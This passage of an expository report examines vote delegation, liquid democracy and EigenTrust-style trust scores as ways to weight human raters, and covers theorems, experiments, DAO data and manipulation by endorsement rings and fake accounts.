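In an exception to their theorem, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia show that both requirements can hold if the system limits how many votes any one rater receives, directly or through others. According to *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), the limit must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of raters. For a million raters, this is about 3.7. This result describes how the limit grows and doesn't give a number for a real group, but such slow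 growth leaves little room for popular delegates.

Halpern and colleagues object that a cap needs a central planner to monitor and control delegations. This objection is serious in politics but matters less for a company that runs its own rating software and can already see every delegation.

A standard inequality shows more directly how weight affects accuracy. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, give it in this form for final voters who err independently:

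$$P(\text{the group is wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2(\mu-n/2)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected number of correct votes, which must be above $n/2$, and $w_i$ is the number of votes that final voter $i$ casts. Squaring the weights makes large ones count heavily. Take 10,000 raters whose final voters are right 60% of the time. If each final voter casts 10 votes, the bound is about two in a billion. At 100 votes each it is 14%, and at 1,000 votes each it is 82%, which guarantees very little. (The true error rates are lower than these bounds.)

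If nobody casts more than $w$ votes, the sum of the squared weights is at most $wn$. For a fixed margin above one half, the probability of error therefore goes to zero as the group grows, provided that the largest weight is a shrinking share of all votes. This condition allows much larger weights than a limit of $\sqrt{\log n}$ does.

Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, the later journal version of the 2021 paper, build their answer to the impossibility theorem on it. They show that delegation does no harm if two conditions hold with a probability that approaches one:

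- The largest weight grows more slowly than the number of raters.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount.

To see why this is enough, suppose delegation raises the average accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the average was below 45% before delegation, a large group voting directly would almost always be wrong, so delegation can hardly do worse. If it was 45% or more, delegation raises it to at least 55%, and the group is almost always right as long as no final voter dominates.

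By the same reasoning, delegation can hardly improve on direct voting in a large group of independent raters whose average competence is already above one half. Berinsky and colleagues get their large gains when delegation raises the average from below one half to above it. Small groups can gain even when everyone is better than a coin toss, as the group of five did.

### Why random delegation spreads votes out

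The impossibility theorem allows any network, including ones built to cause trouble. Berinsky and colleagues instead draw each rater's competence at random from a continuous distribution and let anyone delegate to anyone. They study three models of what people do:

| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Growth of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability | Anyone more competent, with equal chances | At most a power of $n$ below 1 |
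| Confidence-based | Less competent raters more often | Anyone, with equal chances | At most in proportion to $\log n$ |
| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability | Anyone, but more competent people more often | At most in proportion to $\log n$ |

They prove that all three models do no harm and have positive gain, in versions of those requirements that hold with high probability.

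In the confidence-based model, the average competence of those who vote rises because weaker raters delegate more often. Suppose half the raters are right 55% of the time and delegate three times out of four, while the other half are right 75% of the time and delegate one time out of four. The average competence is 65% among all raters but 70% among those who still vote. Delegates are chosen at random, so the delegated votes go to voters who average 70%.

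Each rater in this model receives fewer than one direct delegation on average, so long chains are rare and votes don't pile up. If half of all raters delegate, the average rater receives half a vote from direct delegations, a quarter of a vote from delegations two steps away, and so on, for about two votes in all including their own. In the general continuous model, good raters attract more delegations than poor ones, but only by a limited factor, so the same argument works with some adjustment.

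Berinsky and colleagues analyse the upward model by adding raters one at a time, from the most competent to the least. Each newcomer either votes directly or delegates to a random person already present, and the vote then goes to that person's final voter. A final voter who already has many votes is therefore more likely to get the next one. This concentration is limited because some newcomers always vote directly and start groups of their own.

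A formula in their proof gives the expected weight of the most competent rater, which is roughly $n^p/\Gamma(1+p)$ when each of $n$ raters delegates with probability $p$. (The gamma function $\Gamma$ makes only a small correction here.) In a group of 10,000, that rater holds about 113 votes on average if half the others delegate, and about 1,700 if 80% do. If 90% delegate, which is about the level Butterworth and Booth expect, the average is about 4,100, or 41% of all votes. Even in a group of a million, 90% delegation leaves the top rater with about 26%. The share shrinks to zero as the group grows, but it can be very large in any group that a company might actually assemble.

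In their own experiments, Berinsky and colleagues found that people delegated less often as their competence rose and tended to choose more competent delegates, although in one case a single person ended up with over half the votes. These findings fit the second and third models better than the first. The models leave out people who seek influence for its own sake. They also let everyone choose from the whole group, which rules out the star. The results extend to networks in which each person's acquaintances are a random sample, but in real organisations many people may know the same senior colleague and few others.

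Chatterjee and colleagues keep the network and look for types of network where local delegation works. In their mechanism, a rater delegates only when enough acquaintances are better, and then picks one of those at random. An outer rater in a star network knows only one better person, and so would vote rather than delegate. In networks where everyone knows everyone, this rule does no harm, and it produces a definite gain when the average competence is slightly below one half and enough raters delegate. They also have positive results for several other networks in which nobody has far more connections than the rest.

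They also show that a small amount of delegation is safe in a large group, unless some raters are almost perfectly right or wrong. When 10,000 people vote independently, the number of correct votes typically varies by around 50 from one question to the next, so a handful of delegated votes will rarely decide the outcome, whoever receives them.

### Splitting a vote according to competence

Delegating a whole vote always makes a large change to the weights. In *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi (2021) ask what a group could achieve if raters could split their votes and knew everyone's competence. The goal is to give each rater their log-odds weight, scaled so that the weights add up to the number of raters. Raters whose scaled weight is below 1 keep that much of their own vote and delegate the rest to the others, who each receive exactly enough to reach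 their own scaled weight. No chains are needed because every vote moves at most one step.

Zhang and Grossi apply this to the five raters in Shapley and Grofman's example, who have competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Each weaker rater keeps 36% of a vote and gives 32% to each of the stronger ones, who end up with 1.96 votes each. The group then reaches 92.7% accuracy, the same as with log-odds weights. If raters can only delegate whole votes, the group's highest accuracy is 91.8%, which it reaches when one weaker rater delegates to one stronger rater and everyone else votes.

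The scaled weights also explain the results for the two groups at the start. In the group of five, the best rater should have 2.9 of the five votes, which is a majority, so full delegation loses nothing. In the group of 101, the best rater should have about 2.7 votes. The other hundred should each give up less than 2% of a vote, so full delegation shifts weight in the right direction but by far too much.

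But nobody in a real group calculates these shares centrally. Zhang and Grossi also consider what happens when each rater tries to make the answer cast in their own name as accurate as possible. Each of the hundred would then do best to give a whole vote to the 75% rater instead of splitting it, and the group would be back at 75%. Zhang and Grossi find that the stable outcomes with split votes can be as bad as those with whole votes.

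*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) favours partial abstention, in which people cast only part of their voting power and leave the rest unused. In the example above, the two strong raters could cast a full vote each and the weaker ones 0.18 of a vote each. The ratio between their votes is the same as before, so the group is again right 92.7% of the time. Raters would need to know their own accuracy but not who is more accurate, and no one would accumulate other people's votes.

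Strnad finds that delegating votes has inherent weaknesses as a way to reach correct decisions, even under favorable assumptions. One of those assumptions, which Strnad calls very strong, is that people know exactly how likely they are to be right. Partial abstention also depends on this assumption, because an overconfident rater would cast a full vote instead of partly abstaining.

### When raters share their errors

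Berinsky and colleagues acknowledge that independent voting is unrealistic, and shared errors affect the arguments both for and against delegation. The star is a strong case against delegation because direct voting there becomes nearly perfect, but this happens only if the outer raters err independently. In the earlier example where one question in five misleads everyone, the majority vote of even a very large group is right on only about 80% of questions. Delegating every vote to one person who is right 85% of the time would make that group more accurate, but it would make a large group of independent raters with the same average competence less accurate.

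That calculation assumes that the delegate isn't misled along with everyone else. Average competence doesn't reveal whether that is true, and Gilbert and colleagues show how badly delegation can go wrong as a result. In their model, raters first choose delegates. A public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, then changes how well people judge before the final voters vote. Each rater has a separate competence in each of two possible states, and errors are independent once the state is fixed.

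In the first example, the two states are equally likely. One rater is always right in the first state and right 40% of the time in the second, for an average of 70%. Everyone else is right 60% of the time in both. If people delegate to whoever has the highest average, they all choose that rater, and the group is right 70% of the time. Direct voting in a large group would almost always be right.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from concentration rather than correlation. A rater who was right 70% of the time regardless of the state would have lowered the group's accuracy by exactly as much. The changing state adds a risk that the average hides, since the group is right only 40% of the time in the second state.

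Their second example does depend on shared errors. It has two equally likely states. Half the raters, group A, are right 60% of the time in either state. The other half, group B, are right 30% of the time in the first state and always right in the second, so their average accuracy is 65%. If everyone votes, about 45% of the votes are correct in the first state and 80% in the second. A large group is therefore almost always wrong in the first state and right in the second, which makes its overall accuracy 50%. If each member of B instead delegates to a different member of A, every final voter holds two votes, is right 60% of the time in either state, and errs independently of the others. The group is then almost always right, even though half its members delegated to people with a lower average accuracy than their own.

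The state could also be a feature of the question, if raters fix their delegations before seeing it. When people compare two chatbot answers, for instance, members of B might always be right when the better answer is longer and usually wrong when it is shorter. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, B would score higher than A. Someone choosing delegates by test score would send votes from A to B and make the problem worse.

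Gilbert and colleagues propose three rules that compare raters in each state separately:

- **Better in both states.** A rater delegates only to someone who is more competent by a set margin in each state. This is safe, but nobody may qualify if the ranking of raters changes between states.
- **Much better in one, slightly worse in the other.** The rater chooses at random which state to favour. If delegates are at least 20 points better in the favoured state and at most 10 points worse in the other, an even chance gives an expected improvement of at least 5 points in both.
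- **Better at the end of the chain.** Raters exchange messages about possible paths. A link adds a point in a state where the next person is much better and subtracts one where they are not, and links to anyone much worse are not allowed. A rater uses only paths whose total is not negative in either state, so the final voter is better in both.

The second rule raises average competence but doesn't by itself prevent concentration. The third rule does limit weight if each rater has a limited number of potential followers, but the guaranteed limit can be enormous. It is about 16 billion votes with the same margins of 20 and 10 points and at most three potential followers per rater. All three rules require someone to label who is better than whom in each state, and Gilbert and colleagues leave open how to learn those labels.

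None of the three rules would produce the delegations from B to A that made the group more accurate in the second example. Members of A are 40 points worse than members of B in the second state, and nobody in A is much better than B there to make up for it. Everyone would therefore vote, and the group would still be right only half the time.

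## How people delegate in experiments and on real platforms

Theorists usually have to assume how often people delegate and whom they choose. Two research groups have watched people make these choices on questions with known answers and reached different conclusions about whether delegation helps. Political parties, companies and blockchain organisations provide evidence about who ends up with the votes.

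### Why some delegation can always help

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) start from a case that favours delegation. Everyone wants the group to be right and knows who the experts are and how competent they are. Each of the other voters also knows their own competence, which lies between a coin toss and the experts' level. Errors are independent, and each delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert.

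They prove that in any finite group with at least two non-experts, some equilibrium with delegation is more accurate than a majority vote of everyone. In an equilibrium, nobody can make the group more accurate by changing only their own choice. Everyone has the same goal, so the most accurate pattern of choices must be an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium for everyone to vote, because a person who is barely better than a coin toss could make the group more accurate by delegating. The most accurate pattern must therefore include some delegation. The impossibility theorem of Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia doesn't rule this out, because these voters know the size of the group and can delegate less as it grows.

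Delegation should be rare, however. *Delegation under Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), an earlier presentation of the same work, gives an example with one expert, who is right 70% of the time, and two non-experts, who may each be right anywhere from 50% to 70% of the time. If either non-expert delegates, the expert holds two of the three votes and decides alone. A non-expert's vote therefore matters only if the other non-expert also votes and both disagree with the expert.

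In the best equilibrium, non-experts vote if their competence is above about 57%, so those who vote are right 63.6% of the time on average. A non-expert who is right 60% of the time should therefore vote, even though the expert is right 70% of the time. If both non-experts vote, the probability that they are both right and the expert is wrong is 0.6 × 0.636 × 0.3 = 11.4%, while the probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.364 × 0.7 = 10.2%.

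### Guessing which box holds a prize

To see whether people delegate this sparingly, Mooers and colleagues ran an online experiment with 300 people, mostly students. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and gave each participant a hint and the probability that it was correct. That probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Groups of five had one expert, and groups of fifteen had three. In some rounds non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain.

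| Rule | Best accuracy in theory, groups of 5 | Best accuracy in theory, groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Delegation | 73.1%, if about 21% of non-experts delegate | 84.3%, if 16% delegate |
| Abstention | 72.4%, if 40% abstain | 84.9%, if 40% abstain |

The possible gains are small, and a group of five can easily lose them. If two members delegate to the expert, the expert holds three of the five votes, and the group is right only 70% of the time.

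Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as the best equilibrium requires, but abstained about as often as they should. In groups of five, even when their hints were at least 65% reliable, more than 37% of non-experts delegated, while only 9% abstained when that was the option. Participants learned after each round where the prize had been and how many votes each box had received, but they were still delegating too much in the last ten rounds.

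Delegation was less accurate than a majority vote in three of the four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two rules gave the same result more than 70% of the time, which left few decisions to compare. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data to create 100,000 simulated copies of the experiment. For each copy, they drew participants at random, each with a full record of choices, and formed new groups. They then looked only at decisions on which the two rules disagreed.

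Majority vote was right more often than delegation in 70% of the resampled copies of the experiment with groups of five, and in 67% of those with groups of fifteen. These percentages count copies, not decisions, although Mooers and colleagues describe them in their introduction as majority vote being correct more than two-thirds of the time when the rules disagree. In groups of five, the most likely result was that majority vote was correct on 54% of the disputed decisions and delegation on 46%. Since the rules disagreed about a quarter of the time, the gap over all decisions is only about two percentage points. Resampling can't add information that the original data lacked, and a 70% share is weak evidence that majority vote is better.

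### Judging moving dots

Someone who reads "55% for you, 70% for the expert" may compare the two numbers and delegate without thinking about the rest of the group. The second experiment therefore gave no probabilities. Mooers and colleagues showed 550 online workers screens of 300 moving dots, each for one second. Either 3% or 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants reported the direction they saw, then chose whether to vote or delegate (in other groups, vote or abstain). The experts were the fifth of each group who had been most accurate on the last 40 screens.

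Delegation was again more common than abstention, by 60% in groups of fifteen and by more than 100% in groups of five. Resampling gave clearer results than in the first experiment:

| Task and group size | Copies in which majority vote beat delegation | Copies in which majority vote beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
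| Dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

(Each figure for groups of 125 rests on a single group, so it deserves less confidence than its size suggests.)

On the easier screens, the experts were right 63% of the time, only slightly more often than the non-experts, who were right 58% of the time. Weighting votes by log-odds would count an expert's vote about 1.6 times as much as a non-expert's, so a single delegated vote, which gives the expert a weight of 2, is already too much. Participants thought the experts were right 71% of the time, which would justify a weight of about 2.8. On average, they estimated their own accuracy well. Overrating the experts probably explains some of the delegation, but people with the same beliefs still delegated more than they abstained.

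### Why abstaining did better

Abstention and delegation both remove weak voters' judgments, but delegation also gives their votes to someone else. Suppose a group of fifteen has three experts who are right 70% of the time, six people who are right 65% of the time, and six who are right 55% of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is right 83.3% of the time. If the six weakest abstain, this rises to 85.5%. If they instead delegate to randomly chosen experts, the majority is right only 81.8% of the time, because the three experts hold nine of the fifteen votes and the six people in the middle have little influence.

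Mooers and colleagues think people find this drawback hard to see. People may notice that the expert is more accurate but overlook that when the expert is wrong, every vote delegated to the expert is wrong too. They may also think only about themselves and the expert, and forget that others may be delegating too. Abstaining makes people think about the rest of the group, because they wonder who will vote instead. The high delegation rates among people with reliable hints fit this explanation, though neither experiment tested it directly.

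In theory, the best possible accuracy in groups of five is higher with delegation than with abstention, and for some groups no equilibrium with abstention beats having everyone vote. In the experiments, abstention was about as accurate as a plain majority vote. Its advantages over delegation were that people used it in moderation and that overusing it did less damage.

### Groups whose members knew each other

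Unlike Mooers and colleagues, who chose the experts, Berinsky and colleagues let people find their own. They ran six experiments in 2022 in places such as classrooms and company workshops. The 168 participants worked in groups of 14 to 50 people who already knew one another at least slightly. Each topic had eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether a landmark was in Brazil or how an upcoming football match would end. Participants saw only a description of the topic before deciding whether to answer its questions or name someone in the group to answer for them. Later they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with a majority vote of the same people.

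People delegated 47% of the time, with rates from 22% to 80% depending on the topic. Less accurate participants delegated more. On the fitted curve, someone who is right 43% of the time delegates in about 60% of cases, while someone who is right 88% of the time delegates in about 36%. People also had a modest tendency to choose competent delegates. The rank correlation between competence and delegations received was 0.17, where 1 would mean that more competent people always received more delegations. Overall, this correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, though that is less certain for participants in the middle of the range.

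Votes mostly stayed spread out. Only about 5% of those who answered directly received five or more delegations. Berinsky and colleagues found a worrying concentration in one of 32 combinations of group and topic. They also found that the number of people who controlled half the votes was about the square root of the number of voters, which would be seven people in a group of fifty.

Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was more likely overall to lead to the right answer, but Mooers and colleagues say the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The 32 combinations give 256 group decisions, but these amount to fewer than 256 independent tests because the eight decisions on a topic all depend on the same delegations. The experiments show fairly well that people can find somewhat better judges among their acquaintances, but they don't establish that groups make better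 decisions as a result.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since neither showed a significant difference in accuracy in its raw results. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the quiz groups, roughly the top sixth of participants on a topic were right 88% of the time, while the next-to-lowest group, about a third of the total, were right 60% of the time. Log-odds weights would give someone in the top group nearly five times the weight of someone in the lower one. Delegating to someone in the top group does much less harm than delegating to an expert who is five points better at judging dots.

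The quiz groups also had more possible delegates. In a group of five with one expert, all delegated votes go to the expert. In a classroom, people choose different friends, and some choose poorly, but poor choices also keep votes from concentrating on one person. Quiz participants also delegated a whole topic before seeing it, while the other participants already had a hint or an impression of their own and gave it up when they delegated.

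If a few of the raters who compare chatbot answers are far more competent in medicine, say, and the others know who they are, the quiz results are the better guide to how delegation would work. If raters differ in competence by only a few points, the dot experiment is a closer match. Neither group of researchers tested long delegation chains. Mooers and colleagues didn't let experts pass votes on in the laboratory, and the quiz groups were small.

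### What happens on real platforms

The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010. According to Berinsky and colleagues, one member, a linguistics professor, received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* wrote that the professor's "vote was like a decree". Kling and colleagues (2015) studied the party's voting records. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, cite the study as showing that a few "super voters" collected many of the delegations and that concentration grew over time. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, cite it for the argument that large imbalances of power may be a limited problem in practice. Both readings can be true, because a person can hold many votes without often changing the outcome.

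Google ran an internal voting system called Google Votes from 2012 to 2015. According to Brill and colleagues, it let people rank backup delegates. It also showed users voting and delegation activity. Employees used it for decisions such as which food to offer and which logo to use for a charity event. Little was at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people delegate when a wrong decision has serious consequences.

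The stakes are higher in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage money through software on a blockchain. Members hold tokens that carry votes, which they can delegate. *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers 18 DAOs, with data on more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals from 2021 to 2023. Hall, who advises the research team of the investment firm a16z crypto, summarises the results in an article of the same title on the firm's website.

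Token holders delegated only about 17% of voting power, far below the rates in the quiz groups. Participants in an experiment have to either vote or delegate, while token holders can do nothing. Delegates voted on only 33% of proposals on average, so someone who relies on a typical delegate has no say on about two-thirds of proposals unless they vote themselves. Hall concludes in *Liquid democracy in the wild* that the basic obstacle is low participation, not the excessive delegation that theorists worry about.

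Low participation can itself concentrate voting power. Hall finds that even the most powerful delegates tend to hold a small fraction of all tokens, but a larger share of the votes cast because so many tokens go unused. If a delegate votes with 4% of all tokens and only 10% of tokens are used to vote, that delegate casts 40% of the votes.

Some of the choices look informed. Delegates who vote more often receive more delegations, and small holders delegate more than large ones. Hall and Miyazaki also compare changes over time in organisations that did and didn't build online delegation hubs, and estimate that the hubs raise both delegation and voting. But *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), a study of 14 DAOs, finds that interfaces that rank delegates contribute to centralisation, and Hall advises against sorting delegates by the votes they already hold.

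None of these systems has a ground truth for checking decisions such as what a party stands for or how a DAO spends its money. Activity is also a doubtful sign of competence, since someone can vote on every proposal and judge them badly. Researchers can use records from these platforms to see who has influence, but not whether delegation makes groups more accurate.

### Measuring voting power

Vote counts are a poor measure of influence. Suppose three final voters hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of them can win together, so the person with two votes has as much power as either of the others. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power as the fraction of all possible combinations of the other voters in which adding that voter turns a losing side into a winning one. In this example, the index is one half for all three.

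The standard index gives no power to people who delegate, even if they brought the final voter many votes. Zhang and Grossi extend it by counting a person's vote in a combination only if everyone on the path to the final voter is also in it. They compare two groups of four people in which D casts all four votes and a decision needs three:

| Person | A delegates to B, B to C, C to D | A, B and C each delegate to D |
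|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the chain, a winning combination needs B, C and D, and A adds nothing. Every vote delegated to D comes through C, so the index gives D no more power than C. When the others delegate directly to D, D needs only two of the three and has twice as much power as in the chain. The standard index would give D all the power in both cases.

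In simulations by Zhang and Grossi, power was more equal when people had fewer connections and when they cared more about having power. But the power index describes a fixed set of delegations. Grossi and Nitsche point out that most research has treated delegations as static, while on a real platform the final voters change with the issue and with who takes part.

A simpler measure of concentration is the effective number of final voters. If $s_i$ is the share of votes that final voter $i$ casts, it is

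$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of final voters, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is 10 when ten people cast equal shares of the votes, and about 1.2 when one person casts 91% and nine others cast 1% each. Written with this number, Gilbert and colleagues' bound on error becomes $\exp(-2m^2N_{\text{eff}})$, where $m$ is the amount by which the average competence behind the votes exceeds one half. The bound shrinks as $N_{\text{eff}}$ grows.

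### Simulations of visible popularity

Most delegation platforms show who delegates to whom while people are still choosing, so an early lead can attract more votes. Li and Pournaras simulated this effect. They took 222 voters from a budget vote in the Swiss city of Aarau and let the less expert half delegate to more expert people of similar age, district and political views. They compared a version that hid delegations until the count with one in which each simulated voter could see them and was more likely to choose someone already popular. A parameter $h$ sets the strength of this herding, and popularity has no effect when $h$ is zero.

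The most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when delegations were hidden. With visible delegations, that share rose to 64% at $h=1.5$ and 94% at $h=3$. Voting power across all voters, including those who voted directly, became only slightly more unequal at $h=1.5$, because these delegates couldn't pass votes on.

When Li and Pournaras allowed delegation chains in a separate simulation of 150 voters, almost all voting power went to one person if delegations were visible. If delegations were hidden, the effective number of delegates was about ten, and the most powerful delegate held about 24% of the voting power.

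These simulations assume a value for the strength of herding, $h$. Li and Pournaras consider values from 0 to 1.5 plausible, based on other online networks, but nobody has measured it for delegation. Experiments in other settings show that visible popularity attracts further endorsements. The experiments on delegation so far haven't varied whether people can see one another's choices, so we don't yet know how much hiding those choices would help.

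Concentration also means that more ballots are lost when popular delegates are absent. Li and Pournaras removed the most popular 30% of delegates before the vote. When each voter had named only one delegate, 30% of all ballots were lost if delegations were hidden, and 51% if they were visible at $h=1.5$. With ranked backups and a fallback ballot from every delegator, about 3% were lost in either case.

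## Trust scores computed from a graph of endorsements

A person who delegates stops answering, so the group loses their judgment. The group can avoid this by having everyone answer and also say whose judgment they trust. It can then compute a trust score for each rater from all these endorsements and use the scores to weight the answers.

An endorsement should presumably count for more when it comes from someone with a high score, but that person's score depends on endorsements too. PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford in the 1990s to rank web pages, treats a link from one page to another as an endorsement. It handles the circularity by repeating a simple calculation until the scores stop changing. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the idea to networks where people download files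 from one another's computers and some files are fakes.

### Passing trust around until it settles

Each rater starts with one unit of trust to divide among the others. In EigenTrust, each user's computer counts the good downloads it has had from every other user and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative totals to zero and divides the rest by their sum. If the totals for three users are 6, 2 and −3, their shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. Without this division, malicious users could give one another trust values as high as they liked.

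Suppose A trusts B and C equally, B trusts only C, and C trusts only A. The trust matrix has a row for each rater, showing how that rater divides the unit:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Everyone starts with the same score. In each round, each rater divides their whole score among the people they endorse, in the shares given by their row of $T$. If $t$ is the list of current scores, the next list is $tT$.

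| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Settled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Once the scores settle, $t = tT$, so everyone receives as much trust as they pass on. A and B each have one endorser, but A's score is twice B's because C gives all its trust to A, while A gives only half to B. Mathematicians call such a list of scores an eigenvector of the matrix, hence the name EigenTrust. The calculation is usually fast. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

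The scores also describe a random walk. Someone who keeps moving from a rater to one of the people that rater endorses will spend 40% of the time at A, 20% at B and 40% at C. The walk for fractional delegation was similar, but it stopped when it reached someone who voted. This one never stops, which makes cycles useful, since they carry C's standing back to A. If the three raters had instead delegated to the people they endorsed, nobody would have voted. With trust scores, all three answer and have some weight. A rater whom nobody endorses would still get no weight.

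In a vote among these three, the scores make no difference, because any two of them still outvote the third. In a larger group the scores can change the result, but they aren't the log-odds weights that make a vote most accurate. Kamvar and colleagues note that the shares are only relative, so two people with equal shares may both be excellent or both mediocre. Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009) add in *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks* that someone who trusts only one person gives that person the full unit, whether the trust is strong or weak. The calculation also assumes that endorsements reflect skill, which experiments would need to test.

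### An endorsement ring

Now suppose B gives half of its trust to D instead of giving it all to C, and that D and E endorse only each other. E might be a second account that D created. In each round, half of B's score goes to D and none of it ever comes back. If all five start with equal scores, A, B and C together hold 17% after ten rounds and 5% after twenty. In the end, D and E have everything. (Their own two scores never settle, because they keep swapping them.)

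PageRank and EigenTrust both prevent this with restarts. In each round, raters pass on only part of their score, and the system hands out the rest according to a fixed list $p$:

$$t=(1-a)\,tT+a\,p$$

Here $a$ is the restart rate. EigenTrust restarts at a few pre-trusted users, or seeds. If A is the only seed and the restart rate is 15%, the scores of A, B and C satisfy

$$t_B=0.425\,t_A,\qquad t_C=0.425\,t_A+0.425\,t_B,\qquad t_A=0.15+0.85\,t_C$$

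where 0.425 is half of 0.85. The solution is 0.31 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.19 for C. That leaves 0.37 for D and E, of which D has 0.20, more than either B or C.

The pair receives 0.056 from B in each round and keeps 85% of the trust it already has. Its trust grows until the 15% it loses each round equals the 0.056 it receives, which happens at 0.056/0.15 = 0.37. In general, a ring that endorses nobody else ends up with $1/a$ times the trust it receives from outside each round, here nearly seven times. If D had endorsed A instead of E, D would have scored 0.08 and E would have scored zero.

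A higher restart rate weakens the ring, but it also gives more weight to the seed:

| Restart rate | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

At 50%, A outvotes everyone else combined, so the group is exactly as accurate as A. At 15%, D and E win a weighted vote whenever any other account agrees with them. They would have the same power in a plain majority vote of the five accounts, so the trust scores give almost no protection against capture.

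### Fake accounts and the need for seeds

Spreading restarts over all accounts, as PageRank originally did with pages, rewards people for creating accounts, though it seems fairer than choosing seeds. A ring whose members endorse only each other then gets a share of the total score at least as large as its share of accounts, even if nobody outside endorses it. If D adds 95 fake accounts to the ring, the ring has 97 of 100 accounts and at least 97% of the total score. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) describes this as a known weakness of the original PageRank, which people exploited through "link farming". If all restarts go to A, the 95 extra accounts add nothing to the ring's score, which stays at 37%.

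Some such unequal treatment is unavoidable, because Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is safe from fake identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) includes this result in its review of the main defences. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on the identities of the raters. If an attacker copies the whole network with fake accounts, every rater has a twin with the same endorsements, and a symmetric rule must give the best rater's twin the same score as the best rater. Some asymmetric rules avoid the problem, but they give up the anonymity that voting theorists value.

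Kamvar and colleagues suggest using a very small number of seeds, such as the designers of the network, and leave better ways of choosing them to later research. A bad choice can greatly increase a ring's share of the trust. If the restarts in the example were split equally between A and D, the ring would hold 69% instead of 37%.

A company that hires raters can check their identities and use its own researchers as seeds. This suits cases where raters stand in for the designers, since the scores extend the designers' trust to people they haven't met. But it is a poor fit for public questions, where raters are supposed to get their authority from being a representative sample, not from a chain of trust that starts with people the company picked.

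### Attackers who behave well

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with about 60 honest users and three seeds. When 40% of all users were malicious and endorsed one another in a ring, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, compared with about 10% with EigenTrust. Some of that 10% came from honest users, who mistakenly passed on a fake file 5% of the time. Without the seeds, the attackers greatly raised their scores by forming a ring.

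Attackers did better when they earned some real trust. In a simulation with 20 malicious users, sending good files half the time worked best and made 28% of all downloads fake. Attackers could also divide the work, with some sending only good files and using the trust they earned to endorse others, who sent only fakes. For about 500 good files, this strategy got around 5,000 fakes downloaded, twice as many as when every attacker mixed good files with bad.

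EigenTrust relies on the assumption that someone who supplies good files is also honest about other people. "Spies" exploit this by supplying good files while vouching for people who don't. A rater could do the same by judging answers carefully and then endorsing friends who don't. Test questions wouldn't expose such a rater, whose own answers are good. Kamvar and colleagues also acknowledge that EigenTrust offers no defence against someone who sends good files 99 times and a virus the hundredth time. Similarly, a rater who wanted to influence an AI system on one subject could be honest about everything else.

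Scores can also become concentrated without any attack. In a simulation with 20 honest users, always downloading from the highest-scoring source led to one user providing almost every download they were able to provide. This user was different in each run, so luck seems to have played a large part. Choosing sources at random in proportion to their scores kept the load close to normal. A company that sent every hard question to its highest-scoring rater might create a similar monopoly.

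New users start with a trust score of zero, so the simulated system sends 10% of downloads to users with that score. Someone who creates thousands of accounts could make up most of this group, spread fake files freely and keep honest newcomers from being noticed. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new user solve a puzzle that computers couldn't then solve, such as reading text in an image. AI models now do this easily, so the system would need another way to make creating accounts difficult, such as an identity check.

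### Personal scores

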